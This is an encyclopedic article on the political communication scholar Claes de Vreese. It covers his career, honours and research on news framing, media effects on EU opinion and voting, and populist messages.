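# Claes de Vreese: career and research in political communication

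## Education, posts, leadership and honours

Claes Holger de Vreese (born in Copenhagen in 1974) is a Danish scholar of political communication at the University of Amsterdam, where he has been University Professor of Artificial Intelligence and Society since 2021. He became known for measuring how news coverage affects what Europeans think of the European Union and how they vote, and he later turned to populist messages and the role of algorithms and artificial intelligence in democracy.

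Political communication is the study of how media, politicians and citizens inform and influence one another. In the Carlsberg Foundation's *Prize recipient 2025* (2025), de Vreese briefly describes it as asking how media cover politics, how politicians communicate, and what this does to public opinion and political behaviour. The last question concerns media effects, which are changes in what people know, think or do caused by something they read, saw or heard in the media. Media effects are hard to study because it is hard to show what caused a change. If the readers of a newspaper hostile to the EU dislike the EU more than other people do, the paper may have persuaded them, which would be a media effect, or they may have bought it because they already disliked the EU.

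De Vreese considers the idea that small effects can matter one of his main insights. He told the Carlsberg Foundation that a single message often fails to move a large group but may strongly affect some individuals, and that the same information can work differently in another setting. If 51 per cent of voters in a referendum intend to vote yes and 49 per cent no, for example, news that moves two voters in every hundred from yes to no reverses the result. But a slightly faulty survey can also show a small effect by accident, so claims about small effects require accurate measurement.

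### Education

De Vreese meant to become a journalist. He edited his primary school's newspaper and was making a documentary during his bachelor's degree in film and media studies at the University of Copenhagen. He recalled both in *The 2026 Stevin Prize* (Vețeleanu, 2026), an interview for AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme he co-directs. An exchange took him to Amsterdam in 1996, and he stayed for a master's degree in European communication and then a doctorate under Holli Semetko, a scholar of news framing and election campaigns. He received the doctorate cum laude, the Dutch form of distinction.

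In 2026 he attributed the change of course partly to luck. In 2004 he had given a more specific explanation to På Høyden, a newspaper at the University of Bergen in Norway. He said that seven years earlier he had joined a group studying the quality of news on Dutch public television. An election campaign was under way, and he became interested in how politicians and journalists deal with each other and how both see the public. His thesis was also about television news and examined its coverage of European integration.

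Some accounts date the thesis to 2002 and others to 2003, and both years are correct. *Framing Europe: Television News and European Integration* came out in 2002, and the University of Amsterdam awarded the doctorate for it in 2003, according to the Holberg Prize, the Norwegian foundation that honoured him in 2004. Dutch candidates commonly have the thesis printed before they defend it, so it can have an earlier date than the degree.

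He wrote his dissertation at ASCoR, the Amsterdam School of Communication Research, the university's institute for communication science. ASCoR pushed its doctoral students to publish early. De Vreese told På Høyden that the older custom was to work on a dissertation for four or five years before sending anything to an important journal. He thought it healthier to have to try sooner, because referees teach a beginner a great deal and published articles are an enormous advantage to a young researcher. By age 29 he had 17 articles in refereed journals, two books, five book chapters, more than 35 conference papers and five conference prizes for best paper.

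### Posts

In 2004 de Vreese was an associate professor in Amsterdam. A year later he held the chair in political communication and ran ASCoR, two years after taking his doctorate there. The main posts since then, with dates from the University of Amsterdam and from WAN-IFRA's *Claes H. de Vreese*, a profile by the world association of news publishers, are these:

| Years | Post |
|---|---|
| 2005 onwards | Chair in political communication, University of Amsterdam |
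| 2005–2013 | Director of ASCoR and of NeSCoR, the Netherlands School of Communication Research |
| 2011–2014 | Editor-in-chief, *International Journal of Public Opinion Research* |
| 2013–2016 | Adjunct dean of the social science faculty, University of Amsterdam |
| 2014–2020 | Editor-in-chief, *Political Communication* |
| 2017–2020 | Chair of the Social Science Council of the Dutch academy of sciences |
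| 2020–2021 | President of the International Communication Association |
| 2021 onwards | University Professor of Artificial Intelligence and Society, Amsterdam |
| 2021 onwards | Founding scientific director, Digital Democracy Centre, University of Southern Denmark |

Outside assessors rated ASCoR "Excellent" while he directed it. In 2025 the Carlsberg Foundation credited him with helping to make it the leading and largest European research environment in political communication. His contribution as director is hard to separate from what was already there when he took over. By his own account in 2004, the school had been drawing scholars from all over the world since 1997, when he was still a student.

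He had also founded the Center for Politics and Communication in Amsterdam by the time he described his work in the Holberg Prize's *Media Power* (2017). The center brings together researchers and students from communication science, political science, psychology and sociology. He was editor-in-chief of *Political Communication*, one of the field's main journals, for six years. The post gave him influence because an editor-in-chief picks the referees, or the people who pick them, and has the last word on which studies appear.

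De Vreese also spent time at other institutions during his administrative years. The University of Southern Denmark's *Claes De Vreese* lists a visit to Harvard's Center for European Studies in 2004, a visiting professorship in Zurich in 2007 and a Shorenstein Fellowship at the Harvard Kennedy School in 2017, where he worked on populism. From September 2012 to June 2013 he was a fellow at NIAS, the Dutch institute for advanced study, with a project on news, political cynicism and European politics.

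De Vreese has directed a centre in Denmark since 2021, and in 2025 he said he had worked with teams at the University of Southern Denmark for twenty years. He is an affiliated professor of political science and journalism at the university and holds a chair at the Danish Institute for Advanced Study. From 2017 to 2020 he led a Dutch national council for the social sciences and humanities, which brings together the academy of sciences, the national research funder and the deans of the relevant faculties.

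### President of the International Communication Association

De Vreese was president of the International Communication Association (ICA) from May 2020 to May 2021 and sat on its executive committee from 2019 to 2024. The ICA is a scholarly society for communication research with more than 4,500 members in 80 countries, according to Penn State's *Faculty member elected president of International Communication Association*. Its members elect the president, who first spends a year as president-elect, planning the next annual conference and chairing its programme. The one-year presidency begins when that conference ends, and former presidents stay on the executive committee for some years afterwards.

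As ICA president-elect, de Vreese was responsible for the May 2020 conference on the Gold Coast in Australia. Its theme was "Open Communication". According to the Center for Intercultural Dialogue's *CFP ICA 2020 (Australia)* (2019), ICA invited papers on digital communication, "the lockdown of platforms" and the tensions between data science and open science. According to the University of Münster's *Overview* (2020), open science aims to advance research through transparency and collaboration. Researchers share their data and methods so that others can check the results. Social media companies make this difficult because researchers often have no right to share the posts they obtain from a platform, which prevents others from repeating the analysis.

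ICA's stated aim, as given in NordMedia Network's *(VIRTUAL)ICA2020*, was to deepen a conversation about open science in the field. De Vreese is the last of the 37 authors listed on "An agenda for open science in Communication", a paper for the same conference that appears in the publication list of IFKW, the communication institute of the University of Munich. Three months before the conference, in Ammodo's *Claes de Vreese on trust in science and valuing teamwork*, he named open science, ethical approval and public impact among researchers' newer duties. He called these duties "very good and necessary" but said they double the work on every research plan.

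The pandemic then closed the venue, so ICA cancelled the meeting in Australia and held it online. Speakers recorded their talks and panel discussions in advance and uploaded them to a platform, which was open to participants from 20 to 26 May 2020. There was no common timetable because participants lived in many time zones, so they watched and commented whenever they liked, according to the Hans-Bredow-Institut's *70th Annual Conference of the International Communication Association ICA 2020* (2020). Mazzoni (2020) reported in *ViRe-team at #ica20* that more than 2,000 people took part.

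De Vreese's year as president began and ended with an online conference. Mills (2020) told colleagues in Australia and New Zealand on 31 October, seven months ahead, that the second would be online. The International Communication Association's *71st Annual ICA Conference* (2021) describes another mostly recorded meeting, with a few live events. ICA charged everyone the usual registration fee but dropped its travel grants, normally worth more than 60,000 dollars a year, because no one was travelling.

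It is unclear how far these decisions were his own. A board of directors governs ICA and a permanent staff in Washington runs it, so a president does not close a conference venue alone. His successor, Mary Beth Oliver, chaired the programme for the 2021 meeting, whose theme was care and social justice. The 2020 theme has the clearest connection to him, since he chaired that programme and his own research depended on data from platforms.

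### Grants

De Vreese has received three personal grants, each meant for a different career stage. The Dutch Research Council (NWO) gave him a Veni in 2003, for researchers who have recently taken a doctorate and want to develop their own ideas, and a Vici in 2007, for senior researchers who have shown that they can lead and want to build a group. The University of Amsterdam's account of his funding does not include a Vidi, the NWO grant between the two. From 2015 to 2020 he held a Consolidator Grant from the European Research Council (ERC). These grants are for researchers about seven to twelve years past the doctorate who are strengthening their own team. His paid for Europinions, a project on opinion about the European Union.

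In the 2017 interview with the Holberg Prize, de Vreese said he valued the ERC grant because it gave him time to study one topic for four or five years with the same group of young scholars. Three years later he complained to Ammodo that most Dutch researchers lack this security, moving from one temporary project to the next and spending much of their working time applying for the next grant. He wanted young researchers to receive basic funding instead.

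### Prizes and academies

In 2004, de Vreese became the first winner of the Nils Klim Prize, a Norwegian award for young scholars. The prize was worth 250,000 Norwegian kroner. In its citation, published by the Holberg Prize, the committee called him an "independent, innovative and internationally recognised scholar". It praised how he combined theories and methods from the arts and the social sciences, and emphasised how much he had published by the age of 29.

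The Center for Politics and Communication's *dr. Claes Holger de Vreese* lists ICA's Swanson Career Achievement Award in 2018 and the career award of the Netherlands-Flanders Communication Association in 2019. De Vreese also won two book awards, Harvard's Goldsmith award for the best academic book in 2016 and the best book award of the *International Journal of Press/Politics* in 2018.

In September 2025 de Vreese received one of the two Carlsberg Foundation Research Prizes, which are awarded each year to active Danish researchers, in Denmark or abroad, for crucial contributions to basic research. The other winner was the quantum physicist Klaus Mølmer. Each prize is worth 2 million Danish kroner, of which 1.5 million is for research and 500,000 goes to the winner personally (Carlsberg Foundation, 2025). The committee described de Vreese as a pioneering expert on automation, algorithms and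 artificial intelligence in democratic processes. It gave equal space to his work as an organiser, calling him a "scientific dynamo as a leader for others" and naming the centres he had launched in Amsterdam and Southern Denmark.

In 2026 NWO awarded him the Stevin Prize, worth 1.5 million euros, which he must spend on research and on putting its results to use. It is one of NWO's two top prizes, though some call it the highest award in Dutch science. The Stevin Prize goes to scientists for an exceptional contribution to society, while the other, the Spinoza Prize, mainly honours scientific work. The Stevin Prize dates from 2018, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Spinoza and Stevin prizes for four leading researchers* (2026). De Vreese was the first winner from the University of Amsterdam. The selection committee pointed to his advice to the Danish and Dutch governments, his frequent media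 appearances and the institutions he had built to study social media, technology and democracy. According to the University of Southern Denmark, he has also advised the European Commission and the European Parliament.

In 2004 the committee rewarded the young de Vreese for his articles and methods. The 2025 and 2026 committees rewarded him for his work as a public expert and for building research centres, and said little about any particular result when explaining their choice. The prizes are good evidence of his standing, but they do little to show that any given finding of his is right.

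De Vreese has been a member of the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences since 2016 and of the Royal Holland Society of Sciences since 2019, and he is a Fellow of ICA. The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters elected him to its humanities class in 2026 (Videnskabernes Selskab, *Claes Holger de Vreese*).

De Vreese has doubts about prizes for individuals. He said that winning the Stevin Prize alone felt "a bit strange", and he had raised similar concerns years before he received any of the large prizes. In 2020 he joined the advisory committee of a new award of 1.2 million euros for research teams, and told Ammodo, the foundation behind it, that science had perhaps paid too much attention to individuals. He said he could not do his own research alone, because its questions required the lawyers, behavioural scientists and computer scientists on his project team at the time.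 He did not want to abolish individual awards, since some scientists do important work on their own. He told Vețeleanu that the contributions to a study, including the idea, the funding, the laboratory, the analysis and the rewriting, are equally important. His own prize money does support collaboration, since three quarters of the Carlsberg sum and all of the Stevin sum must go into his work, most of which he does with other people.

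## How news coverage affects opinion about Europe and voting

According to the Holberg Prize, De Vreese's thesis, *Framing Europe*, covered several countries and dealt with how news affects opinion and voting. Much of his later work on Europe follows the rule that anyone who claims the news changed people's minds should first find out what the news contained.

### How a news frame works

A news frame is the angle from which a report presents an issue, stressing some aspects and leaving others out. If the EU set up a fund for poor regions and the Netherlands had to pay in 600 million euros a year, one Dutch newspaper might run the headline "EU fund to cost each household 75 euros" and quote an economist on what Dutch exporters might get back. Another might run "Prime minister gambles on EU fund as election nears" and quote a pollster. Both reports would give the size of the fund and the Dutch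 share. The first uses an economic frame, while the second is strategic news, which treats politics as a contest of tactics and winners rather than a choice between policies.

In *News framing* (2005), de Vreese divides the framing process into stages. The first is frame-building, in which the journalist arrives at an angle. Editorial policy and news values (a newsroom's sense of what makes a good story) influence that choice, as do politicians and social movements outside the newsroom. The second reporter may have chosen the election angle because her editor wanted more on the campaign, or because an opposition spokesman suggested it. The frame then appears in parts of the report such as the headline, opening, quotations and ending.

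De Vreese calls the next stage frame-setting, in which the news report interacts with what a reader already knows and believes. Someone who reads about the 75 euros may ask whether the fund is worth the money, while someone who reads about the gamble may ask whether the prime minister means what he says. A reader with firm views on the EU may not change her mind either way. If enough readers change their minds, the frame can affect an election or a referendum as well as private opinions.

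De Vreese defines framing broadly. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had used a narrower definition in their experiments, which changed only the wording of a scenario about a fatal disease. De Vreese objected that most political issues cannot be reduced to two identical scenarios in different words. His definition suits real news better, but it makes effects harder to interpret. For example, only one of the two reports on the fund gives the price per household, so if its readers turn against the fund, they may be reacting to that figure rather than to the report's angle. Experimenters limit this problem by giving everyone the same core paragraphs and varying only the opening and the ending.

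He also distinguishes issue-specific frames, which fit a single topic, from generic frames, which can appear in news on almost any topic. Coverage of the American budget deficit went through frames that researchers labelled "talk", "fight", "impasse" and "crisis", which describe that dispute closely but are little use for studying news about the euro. Generic frames include conflict, human interest, morality and economic consequences. They lose some detail but let researchers compare Danish news with Dutch news, or this year's news with last year's. De Vreese wanted to make such comparisons, so his work on Europe relies mainly on generic frames.

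### Linking the news to the voter

To find out whether frames affect voters, researchers need to know who saw which news. Linkage analysis estimates this by combining survey answers with a content analysis, the systematic coding of media reports. Each person gets a score for the news they are likely to have seen.

In an invented example, coders rate every story about the EU in two newspapers from −2 (very unfavourable) to +2 (very favourable). The Courier averages +0.5 and the Herald −1.0. Two voters, Anna and Bram, report how many days a week they read each paper, and the researcher multiplies those days by the paper's average score.

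| Voter | Days with the Courier | Days with the Herald | Exposure score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 6 | 1 | (6 × 0.5) + (1 × −1.0) = 2.0 |
| Bram | 1 | 5 | (1 × 0.5) + (5 × −1.0) = −4.5 |

Anna reads a newspaper seven times a week and Bram reads one six times, so a survey that measured only how often people read a newspaper would treat them as nearly the same. The exposure score distinguishes them. It also improves on studies that compare a whole country's coverage with its average opinion, such as *News coverage and support for European integration, 1990-2006* (2008), because those studies cannot show whether the people who changed their minds were the ones who saw the coverage.

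Bram may have chosen the Herald because he already disliked the EU. De Vreese usually addresses this objection with a panel survey, which questions the same people several times. The researcher compares Bram with people who held the same opinion at the first interview but read different papers, and checks whether he has become more hostile than they have by the second interview. This removes much of the problem, but if Bram was already growing more hostile to the EU and picked up the Herald for that reason, the analysis would wrongly attribute the change to the newspaper.

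In an experiment, the researcher randomly assigns the articles, so Bram's tastes no longer determine what he reads. But participants usually read one or two articles because someone asked them to, and answer questions soon afterwards. The experiment shows that a frame can change opinions, but not how often voters come across that frame in a real campaign, or whether its effect lasts when they hear other things too. Linkage analysis covers weeks of news that people chose for themselves, but it is weaker evidence of cause.

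De Vreese and Andreas Schuck, a frequent co-author in Amsterdam, used both methods in *Reversed Mobilization in Referendum Campaigns* (2009), a study of the 2005 Dutch referendum on an EU constitution. They suspected that favourable news might alarm opponents of the constitution and prompt them to vote against it. In an experiment with 687 people, EU sceptics who read positive news about the constitution became more likely to vote, and to vote against it. A content analysis of 6,370 news items showed that the real coverage had been positive. In a panel of 642 people, opponents who had seen more of that coverage were also more likely to vote. Self-selection could explain the panel result but not the experimental one, so the two together make a stronger case.

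Linkage analysis also depends on people's memory and honesty. *Comparing Estimates of News Consumption from Survey and Passively Collected Behavioral Data*, by other researchers, confirmed that people report watching more television news in surveys than automatic records of their behaviour show. Random errors in self-reports tend to hide real effects. Systematic errors can create false ones, since someone who wants to look like a good citizen may exaggerate both how much news he watches and how often he votes. De Vreese co-wrote a book about the measurement problem with Neijens, Araujo and colleagues, which covers alternatives to self-reports such as eye tracking and digital records.

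The method also assumes that everyone who reads the Herald sees the same coverage. That was reasonable for printed newspapers and evening television, but it describes social media poorly because each user's feed is different. In their book on framing effects, Lecheler and de Vreese accept that new platforms and habits are forcing researchers to re-examine the theory's core assumptions.

### Strategic news and cynicism

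American researchers had already linked strategic news to political cynicism, the belief that politicians act mainly out of self-interest. *News framing* lists five features of strategic news: it concentrates on winning and losing, uses the language of war and games, presents politics as a show with performers and an audience, focuses on candidates' style, and gives weight to polls. Voters who hear every day that a policy is a trick to win votes may conclude that politicians care about nothing else, and may then stop voting.

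De Vreese and his former supervisor, Holli Semetko, tested this account during Denmark's 2000 referendum on adopting the euro. For *Cynical and engaged* (2002), they interviewed a nationally representative panel twice and coded the national news about the campaign. Cynicism rose during the campaign. Exposure to strategic news contributed to the rise and gave people a worse opinion of the campaign. Yet turnout remained high, and they concluded that the American findings on news, cynicism and participation needed to be modified for other countries and kinds of vote.

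The evidence on cynicism is stronger than the evidence on turnout because the researchers could compare cynicism among people who had seen different amounts of strategic news. High national turnout shows that cynicism did not stop Danes from voting in large numbers, but turnout might have been higher with different coverage. The decision also mattered a great deal to Denmark, and a cynical voter may take part in an important referendum but skip a dull election.

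Cynicism may also affect how people vote. In *The effects of strategic news on political cynicism and vote choice*, Elenbaas and de Vreese (2008) surveyed 720 young voters about a referendum on European integration. Those who had seen more strategic news were more cynical, and more cynical voters were more likely to vote no. The study suggests that strategic news can lead to a no vote by making people cynical, even if it contains no arguments against the proposal. But the opposition could also come first, since a young voter who opposes a proposal backed by the government may become cynical about the politicians promoting it.

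### What voters already believe

Frame-setting depends on voters' existing beliefs, which for the EU include their views on immigration. In *Projecting EU Referendums*, De Vreese and Boomgaarden (2005) used identical surveys of 1,444 Danes and 2,396 Dutch people from November 2002. They asked respondents whether they supported European integration and how they would vote in a hypothetical referendum on admitting new members to the EU. They also measured factors other scholars had proposed as explanations, such as education, expectations about the economy and satisfaction with the national government.

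Hostility to immigration was the strongest predictor in both countries. With other factors held constant, each extra point on a five-point scale of hostility reduced the odds of a yes vote by 73 per cent in Denmark and 61 per cent in the Netherlands. De Vreese and Boomgaarden argued that people who readily divide others into insiders and outsiders, and think badly of outsiders, will also dislike a union that brings different nations together. They considered this tendency more important than attachment to one's own country.

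The survey was a single snapshot and did not measure news use, so it cannot show where the hostility came from. People may also adopt both opinions from a party or newspaper they trust. Still, the result matters for studies of media effects. If one newspaper's readers are more hostile to immigrants than another's, a researcher who does not account for this may blame the newspaper for a difference that already existed.

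The study measured opinion about the EU in a way that was common at the time, by combining answers to five statements into one score. The statements included "European integration is being pushed too fast" and one saying that the country's membership is a good thing. Someone who likes membership but wants integration to slow down gets a middling score, and so does someone with no strong feelings about either. The five answers were also less consistent with one another in the Netherlands than in Denmark. De Vreese and Boomgaarden recognised that voters might distinguish between a wider union, with more members, and a deeper one, with more powers.

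Europinions, the project de Vreese ran with his European Research Council grant, aimed mainly to identify the separate dimensions of opinion about the EU and see how each develops. It followed attitudes to the EU over time, along with media coverage and voting. He told the Holberg Prize in 2017 that opinion on the EU "is not just a matter of liking the EU" or wanting more or less of it. A person can support the euro and be very dissatisfied with how democratic the EU's institutions are, or the reverse.

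Measuring different attitudes towards the EU separately can reveal media effects that a single scale would obscure. Suppose a scandal in Brussels lowers people's trust in EU institutions but leaves their support for the euro unchanged. A single scale from against to for would record a slight fall or none, and a researcher might conclude that the news had hardly mattered, whereas a separate scale for trust would show a larger effect. De Vreese also found that the prominence of the EU in the news varies widely between countries, from the top of the agenda to almost complete neglect, so one country's results may not hold in another.

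Voters also bring party loyalties to the news they read. In *Political parties, motivated reasoning and issue framing effects* (2010), Slothuus and de Vreese ran two experiments within a representative survey in Denmark. One used a news article about letting private companies provide home care for the elderly. The version that favoured the idea had a headline saying it could improve the quality of care. Some participants read that the Social Democrats had made this case, and others read that the Liberals had. The text was otherwise identical, so any difference in their reactions came from the party's name.

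Slothuus and de Vreese found that people were more likely to accept a frame when their own party promoted it. This bias was stronger on an issue that divided the parties than on one where they largely agreed, and stronger among people who knew more about politics. They explain it by motivated reasoning, the habit of judging an argument by whether it supports what one wants to believe. Voters in real campaigns usually know who is speaking, so a frame that persuades people in an experiment that names no politician or party may fail with supporters of a rival party.

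The experiment showed everyone the party's name, but many voters pay little attention to campaigns. In *The moderating role of identification and campaign exposure in party cueing effects*, Azrout and de Vreese point out that a party can guide only the supporters who come across its position, a condition earlier research had not studied directly.

### Conflict in the news and turnout

Strategic news is about politicians' tactics, while a conflict frame stresses disagreement between people, groups or institutions. Disagreement may encourage people to vote by showing them that their options differ. In *Who's Afraid of Conflict?* (2016), Schuck, Vliegenthart and de Vreese tested this idea in the 2009 European Parliament elections, when only 43 per cent of EU citizens voted.

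Fifty-eight coders analysed 48,982 news stories from all 27 member states, published or broadcast in the three weeks before the European Parliament election. For stories about the EU and the election, they recorded whether the story mentioned two or more sides, a disagreement, a personal attack, or one actor blaming another. The share of yes answers gave each newspaper or news programme a conflict score between 0 and 1. National averages ranged from 0.05 in Lithuania to 0.47 in France. The researchers also surveyed people online in 21 countries about a month before the election and just after it, and 22,806 people answered both surveys. They then multiplied each person's use of each newspaper and programme by its conflict score.

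People who had seen more conflict news were more likely to vote than others who had expressed the same intention a month earlier. The link was stronger in countries whose news was more favourable to the EU, perhaps because conflict stands out more there. This second result is fragile because it is significant at the usual 5 per cent level only in a one-sided test, which checks for an effect in the predicted direction alone.

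The conflict score also counts both policy disagreements and personal attacks, which may affect voters differently. Two parties that disagree about farm subsidies give voters a choice, but a personal attack may put them off.

A more basic problem is that the conflict measure was almost the same as a measure of how much news people consumed. The correlation between the two was 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. People who follow a lot of news see more conflict, but they also see more of everything else in the news. Fazekas and Larsen (2015), in *Media Content and Political Behavior in Observational Research*, therefore argued that the original conclusion did not hold. Using the same method, they reached the same conclusion about turnout when they measured exposure to news without conflict.

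In *Matching Theory and Data*, Schuck, Vliegenthart and de Vreese (2015) admitted one error, a mistake in merging files that had left Bulgaria out, so the analysis covered 20 countries. They defended the rest, arguing that theory gave them a reason to expect an effect from conflict in the news, while the critics had no comparable reason to expect one from its absence. The critics' example also came from a different survey that had questioned people only once. In Schuck and colleagues' own panel, conflict news had a larger effect than news without conflict or news use in general. They declined to enter the wider debate about self-reported media use but noted that they had asked about particular newspapers and programmes, as specialists recommend.

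The new comparisons are a better answer than the appeal to theory. A good theory helps researchers decide what to measure, but it cannot show that conflict in the news led people to vote if another feature of the coverage predicts turnout almost as well. Schuck and colleagues themselves called experiments "obviously superior" for establishing causes and said researchers had no settled way of combining data on news content with survey data. Their study makes it plausible that conflict encourages voting, but an experiment that varied only the conflict in otherwise identical stories would be a stronger test.

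Conflict may also do harm that a study of turnout would miss. *Will Conflict Tear Us Apart*, which de Vreese co-wrote, argues that messages containing opposing views can strengthen people's existing opinions and so push the two sides further apart.

### Do small effects matter?

Conflict news had a small effect on turnout. In the simpler version of the analysis, a voter with a 50 per cent chance of voting at the lowest level of conflict news (0) would have about a 60 per cent chance at the highest (14), so each extra point adds less than one percentage point. Education and contact with a campaign also predicted turnout, and people's stated intention to vote predicted it far more strongly.

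De Vreese and his co-authors replied in 2015 that large effects are unlikely in a study of this kind, because it measures only changes within a few weeks, after accounting for what people already intended to do. If years of news have made someone a regular voter, that influence is already part of the intention she reports at the first interview, so the study does not count it as a media effect.

The Dutch referendum study supports de Vreese's broader argument, which he made to the Carlsberg Foundation in 2025, that small effects "can be meaningful and consequential". Favourable news brought opponents of the constitution to the polls, an effect that a study of only the average voter could have missed.

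If people slightly exaggerate how much news they follow, or if readers differ in ways the survey did not measure, the resulting error could produce a link as weak as the one between conflict news and turnout. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias. Small effects therefore deserve the most confidence when they also appear in an experiment, as in the Dutch study.

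## Populist messages and their effects

Populist communication consists of messages that set a good, ordinary people against a bad elite or an outside group. De Vreese studied it while support for populist parties was rising. In *Political Journalism in a Populist Age* (2017), the paper he wrote at Harvard, he cites figures showing that between the 1960s and the 2010s, the average vote share in Western democracies rose from 6.7 to 13.4 per cent for right-wing populist parties and from 2.4 to 12.7 per cent for left-wing ones. Most explanations for this growth concerned economic insecurity, migration and cultural change. De Vreese objected that researchers had paid much less attention to what populists say and whether it persuades anyone.

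### Populism as a feature of messages

In *Populism as an Expression of Political Communication Content and Style*, de Vreese, Esser and colleagues (2018) begin with the message, whereas researchers often begin with a list of populist parties and then look at how those parties behave. They look for certain claims (the content) and the ways of presenting them that tend to accompany those claims (the style). Any speaker can use these to some degree. A mainstream prime minister who attacks "the elite" in one speech out of ten would count as slightly populist, and an opposition leader who does so in eight as much more populist. Researchers can measure how populist newspapers and ordinary citizens are in the same way.

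Populist content can have three elements, all of which appear in this invented sentence: "Ordinary Danes cannot pay their bills because corrupt politicians give their money to immigrants." "Ordinary Danes" appeals to the people, "corrupt politicians" attacks an elite, and the ending excludes immigrants from those who deserve the money. The other types of populism in the article leave out one or two of these elements.

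| Type | Elements | Version of the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | People | Ordinary Danes cannot pay their bills. |
| Anti-elitist | People, elite | Ordinary Danes cannot pay their bills because corrupt politicians waste their money. |
| Excluding | People, outside group | Ordinary Danes cannot pay their bills because immigrants take their money. |
| Complete | All three | Ordinary Danes cannot pay their bills because corrupt politicians give their money to immigrants. |

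A left-wing populist might target bankers instead of immigrants. The definition covers both, which makes it useful for comparing countries, but it also covers much of ordinary politics. Nearly every candidate talks about ordinary people at some point, so researchers learn little about a politician from "empty populism" unless they also count how often the other elements occur.

### The view that populism is a set of ideas

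Many political scientists define populism by its ideas. *A Right‐Wing Populist Turn in the Conservative Party of Canada* quotes the best-known definition of this kind, by Cas Mudde and Cristóbal Rovira Kaltwasser, who call populism a "thin-centered ideology" that divides society into a pure people and a corrupt elite and holds that politics should express the people's general will. It is thin because it includes few positions on issues such as taxes or schools, so populists combine it with a fuller ideology such as socialism or conservatism.

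De Vreese and his co-authors accept most of this. They describe populism as the expression of that thin ideology in language, and they call the fuller ideologies behind it "truly important". But they add that the language matters as much as the ideas. Linda Bos, who worked with de Vreese on both experiments described below, writes in *Populist rhetoric* (2025) that this moves attention from the speaker to the message. The two camps therefore disagree more about where to look for populism than about what it is. The clearest break comes in the 2018 article, where de Vreese and his co-authors tell researchers to stop sorting politicians into populists and others.

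One argument for studying populist language is that ideas change as people pass them on. The Loop's *Populist communication* gives the examples of a journalist who puts a quotation in context and a user who adapts a post to a platform. But it may be impossible to separate the language from the ideology. PsyPost's *Populist appeals often signal ideology even when no policies are mentioned* reports a study by the political scientist Fabian Guy Neuner, who found that populist wording can lead people to see a politician as conservative or in favour of restricting immigration. This makes it hard to measure the effect of populist language alone, because readers may be reacting to policies they assume the politician supports.

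### Blaming the EU or the government

Hameleers, Bos and de Vreese (2017), in *They did it*, tested one part of populist communication, the accusation that people in power have caused everyone else's troubles. They randomly assigned 721 Dutch citizens to read one of seven versions of a short online newspaper article about a forecast that the Netherlands would lose 118,000 jobs in 2014 and another 100,000 in 2015. Four versions blamed the "failing policy" of either the EU or the Dutch government and described citizens as either angry or afraid. Two described the anger or fear but blamed nobody, and one gave only the forecast.

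Participants then said in their own words who was responsible. Reading that the EU was to blame multiplied the odds of naming the EU by 21, and reading that the government was to blame multiplied the odds of naming the government by about 5.5. These effects are large, but participants had just read the answer in the article. When they rated responsibility on a scale from 1 to 7, the articles blaming the EU raised its average rating only from 4.39 to 4.78, and the articles blaming the government did not significantly raise the government's average rating.

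Both accusations also strengthened the belief that politicians fail to represent ordinary citizens, by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. They did not significantly strengthen the harsher belief that politics sets good people against corrupt politicians. People's answers to the three questions about that belief were not very consistent with one another, so the study could easily have missed a small effect.

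Hameleers and colleagues expected people to defend a group they feel part of, so someone proud of being Dutch would reject an attack on the Dutch government. Strongly attached participants did rate the government almost the same whether the article blamed it (4.78) or nobody (4.74). Weakly attached participants rated it 4.92 when the article blamed the government and 4.28 when it blamed nobody, but their rating was highest, at 5.37, when the article blamed the EU. These readers may have come away with a general resentment of people in power rather than the particular accusation they had read. There were probably few weakly attached participants, since the average attachment was 5.43 out of 7 and the researchers counted only people at about 4 or below as weakly attached.

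Attachment to Europe did not affect how far people accepted that the EU was to blame, although those who felt less European became more populist in their attitudes. Fear was more persuasive than anger when the article blamed the EU. When it blamed the government, the results were mixed, and anger worked better among people with weak ties to the Netherlands.

The participants were unusually careful readers. Before the experiment, a short text told people to answer "don't know" to a question about their interest in television news, and the researchers excluded the 1,180 (62 per cent) who did not. The accusations were also mild. An opposition leader can blame unemployment on the government's failing policy without claiming that an elite has betrayed the people, so the experiment is better evidence about blame than about populism in general.

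### The sixteen-country experiment

In *Start Spreading the News* (Hameleers, Bos and colleagues, 2018), De Vreese and 28 co-authors tested the elements of populist communication separately and in combination. Early in 2017 they ran the same online experiment in fifteen European countries and Israel. They analysed the answers of 15,412 people after removing 2,185 who had not paid attention.

Each participant read one of eight versions of a news item in which an invented foundation, FutureNow, predicted that people's money would soon buy less. The plainest version gave only the facts. Others presented the country's hardworking people as victims, blamed politicians, immigrants or the very rich, or combined these elements. Participants then rated how willing they were to share the item, talk to a friend about it and sign an online petition supporting the foundation. The average of the three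 ratings was their score for political engagement.

Neither presenting the people as victims nor blaming politicians had an effect on its own, but together they made participants more willing to act. The team expected complete populism to have the strongest effect because it blames two groups. But blaming the rich made no difference, and blaming immigrants made participants less willing to act.

The team suggested that readers did not find immigrants a credible culprit because they see the cost of living as a problem for politicians to solve. The questions could also explain the result. Someone who dislikes an attack on immigrants will not share it or sign a petition for the foundation behind it, but may be more eager to vote against the politicians who say such things. That person's low score would show that they rejected the message, not that they had lost interest in politics.

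Results also varied by country. Blaming politicians increased engagement only where unemployment was average or higher. Blaming immigrants discouraged people most where unemployment was high, but not at all in countries with large right-wing populist parties, such as Switzerland and Poland. The number of immigrants arriving in a country made no difference. These comparisons are tentative because they rest on only sixteen countries, which differ in many other ways. In some of them, the survey companies also had trouble reaching people with little education or a low income.

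### What a single reading can show

Participants in the Dutch experiment spent an average of 66 seconds on the article and answered the questions soon afterwards. As with the experiments on news about Europe, the results show that the wording affected their answers, but not that the effect lasted. Hameleers and colleagues point out that people who choose such articles every day may be more strongly affected.

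*The bi-directional relationship between perceived populist ad exposure and trust in democracy* (2026) uses a panel survey that followed people through Belgium's 2024 federal election campaign, with 891 people in the last of three rounds. People who reported seeing more populist advertisements later trusted democracy less, and those who trusted democracy less later reported seeing more of the advertisements. Exposure and distrust may reinforce each other, but the survey recorded only what people believed they had seen, and those who have lost trust in democracy may notice such advertisements more.

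Neither of de Vreese's two experiments varied who was speaking. According to *Winning votes and changing minds* (2025), populist arguments do change voters' views on an issue when they come from a candidate those voters are already inclined to support. This result agrees with his earlier Danish finding that people accept a frame more readily from their own party, and suggests that populist language is better at rallying supporters than at winning over opponents.

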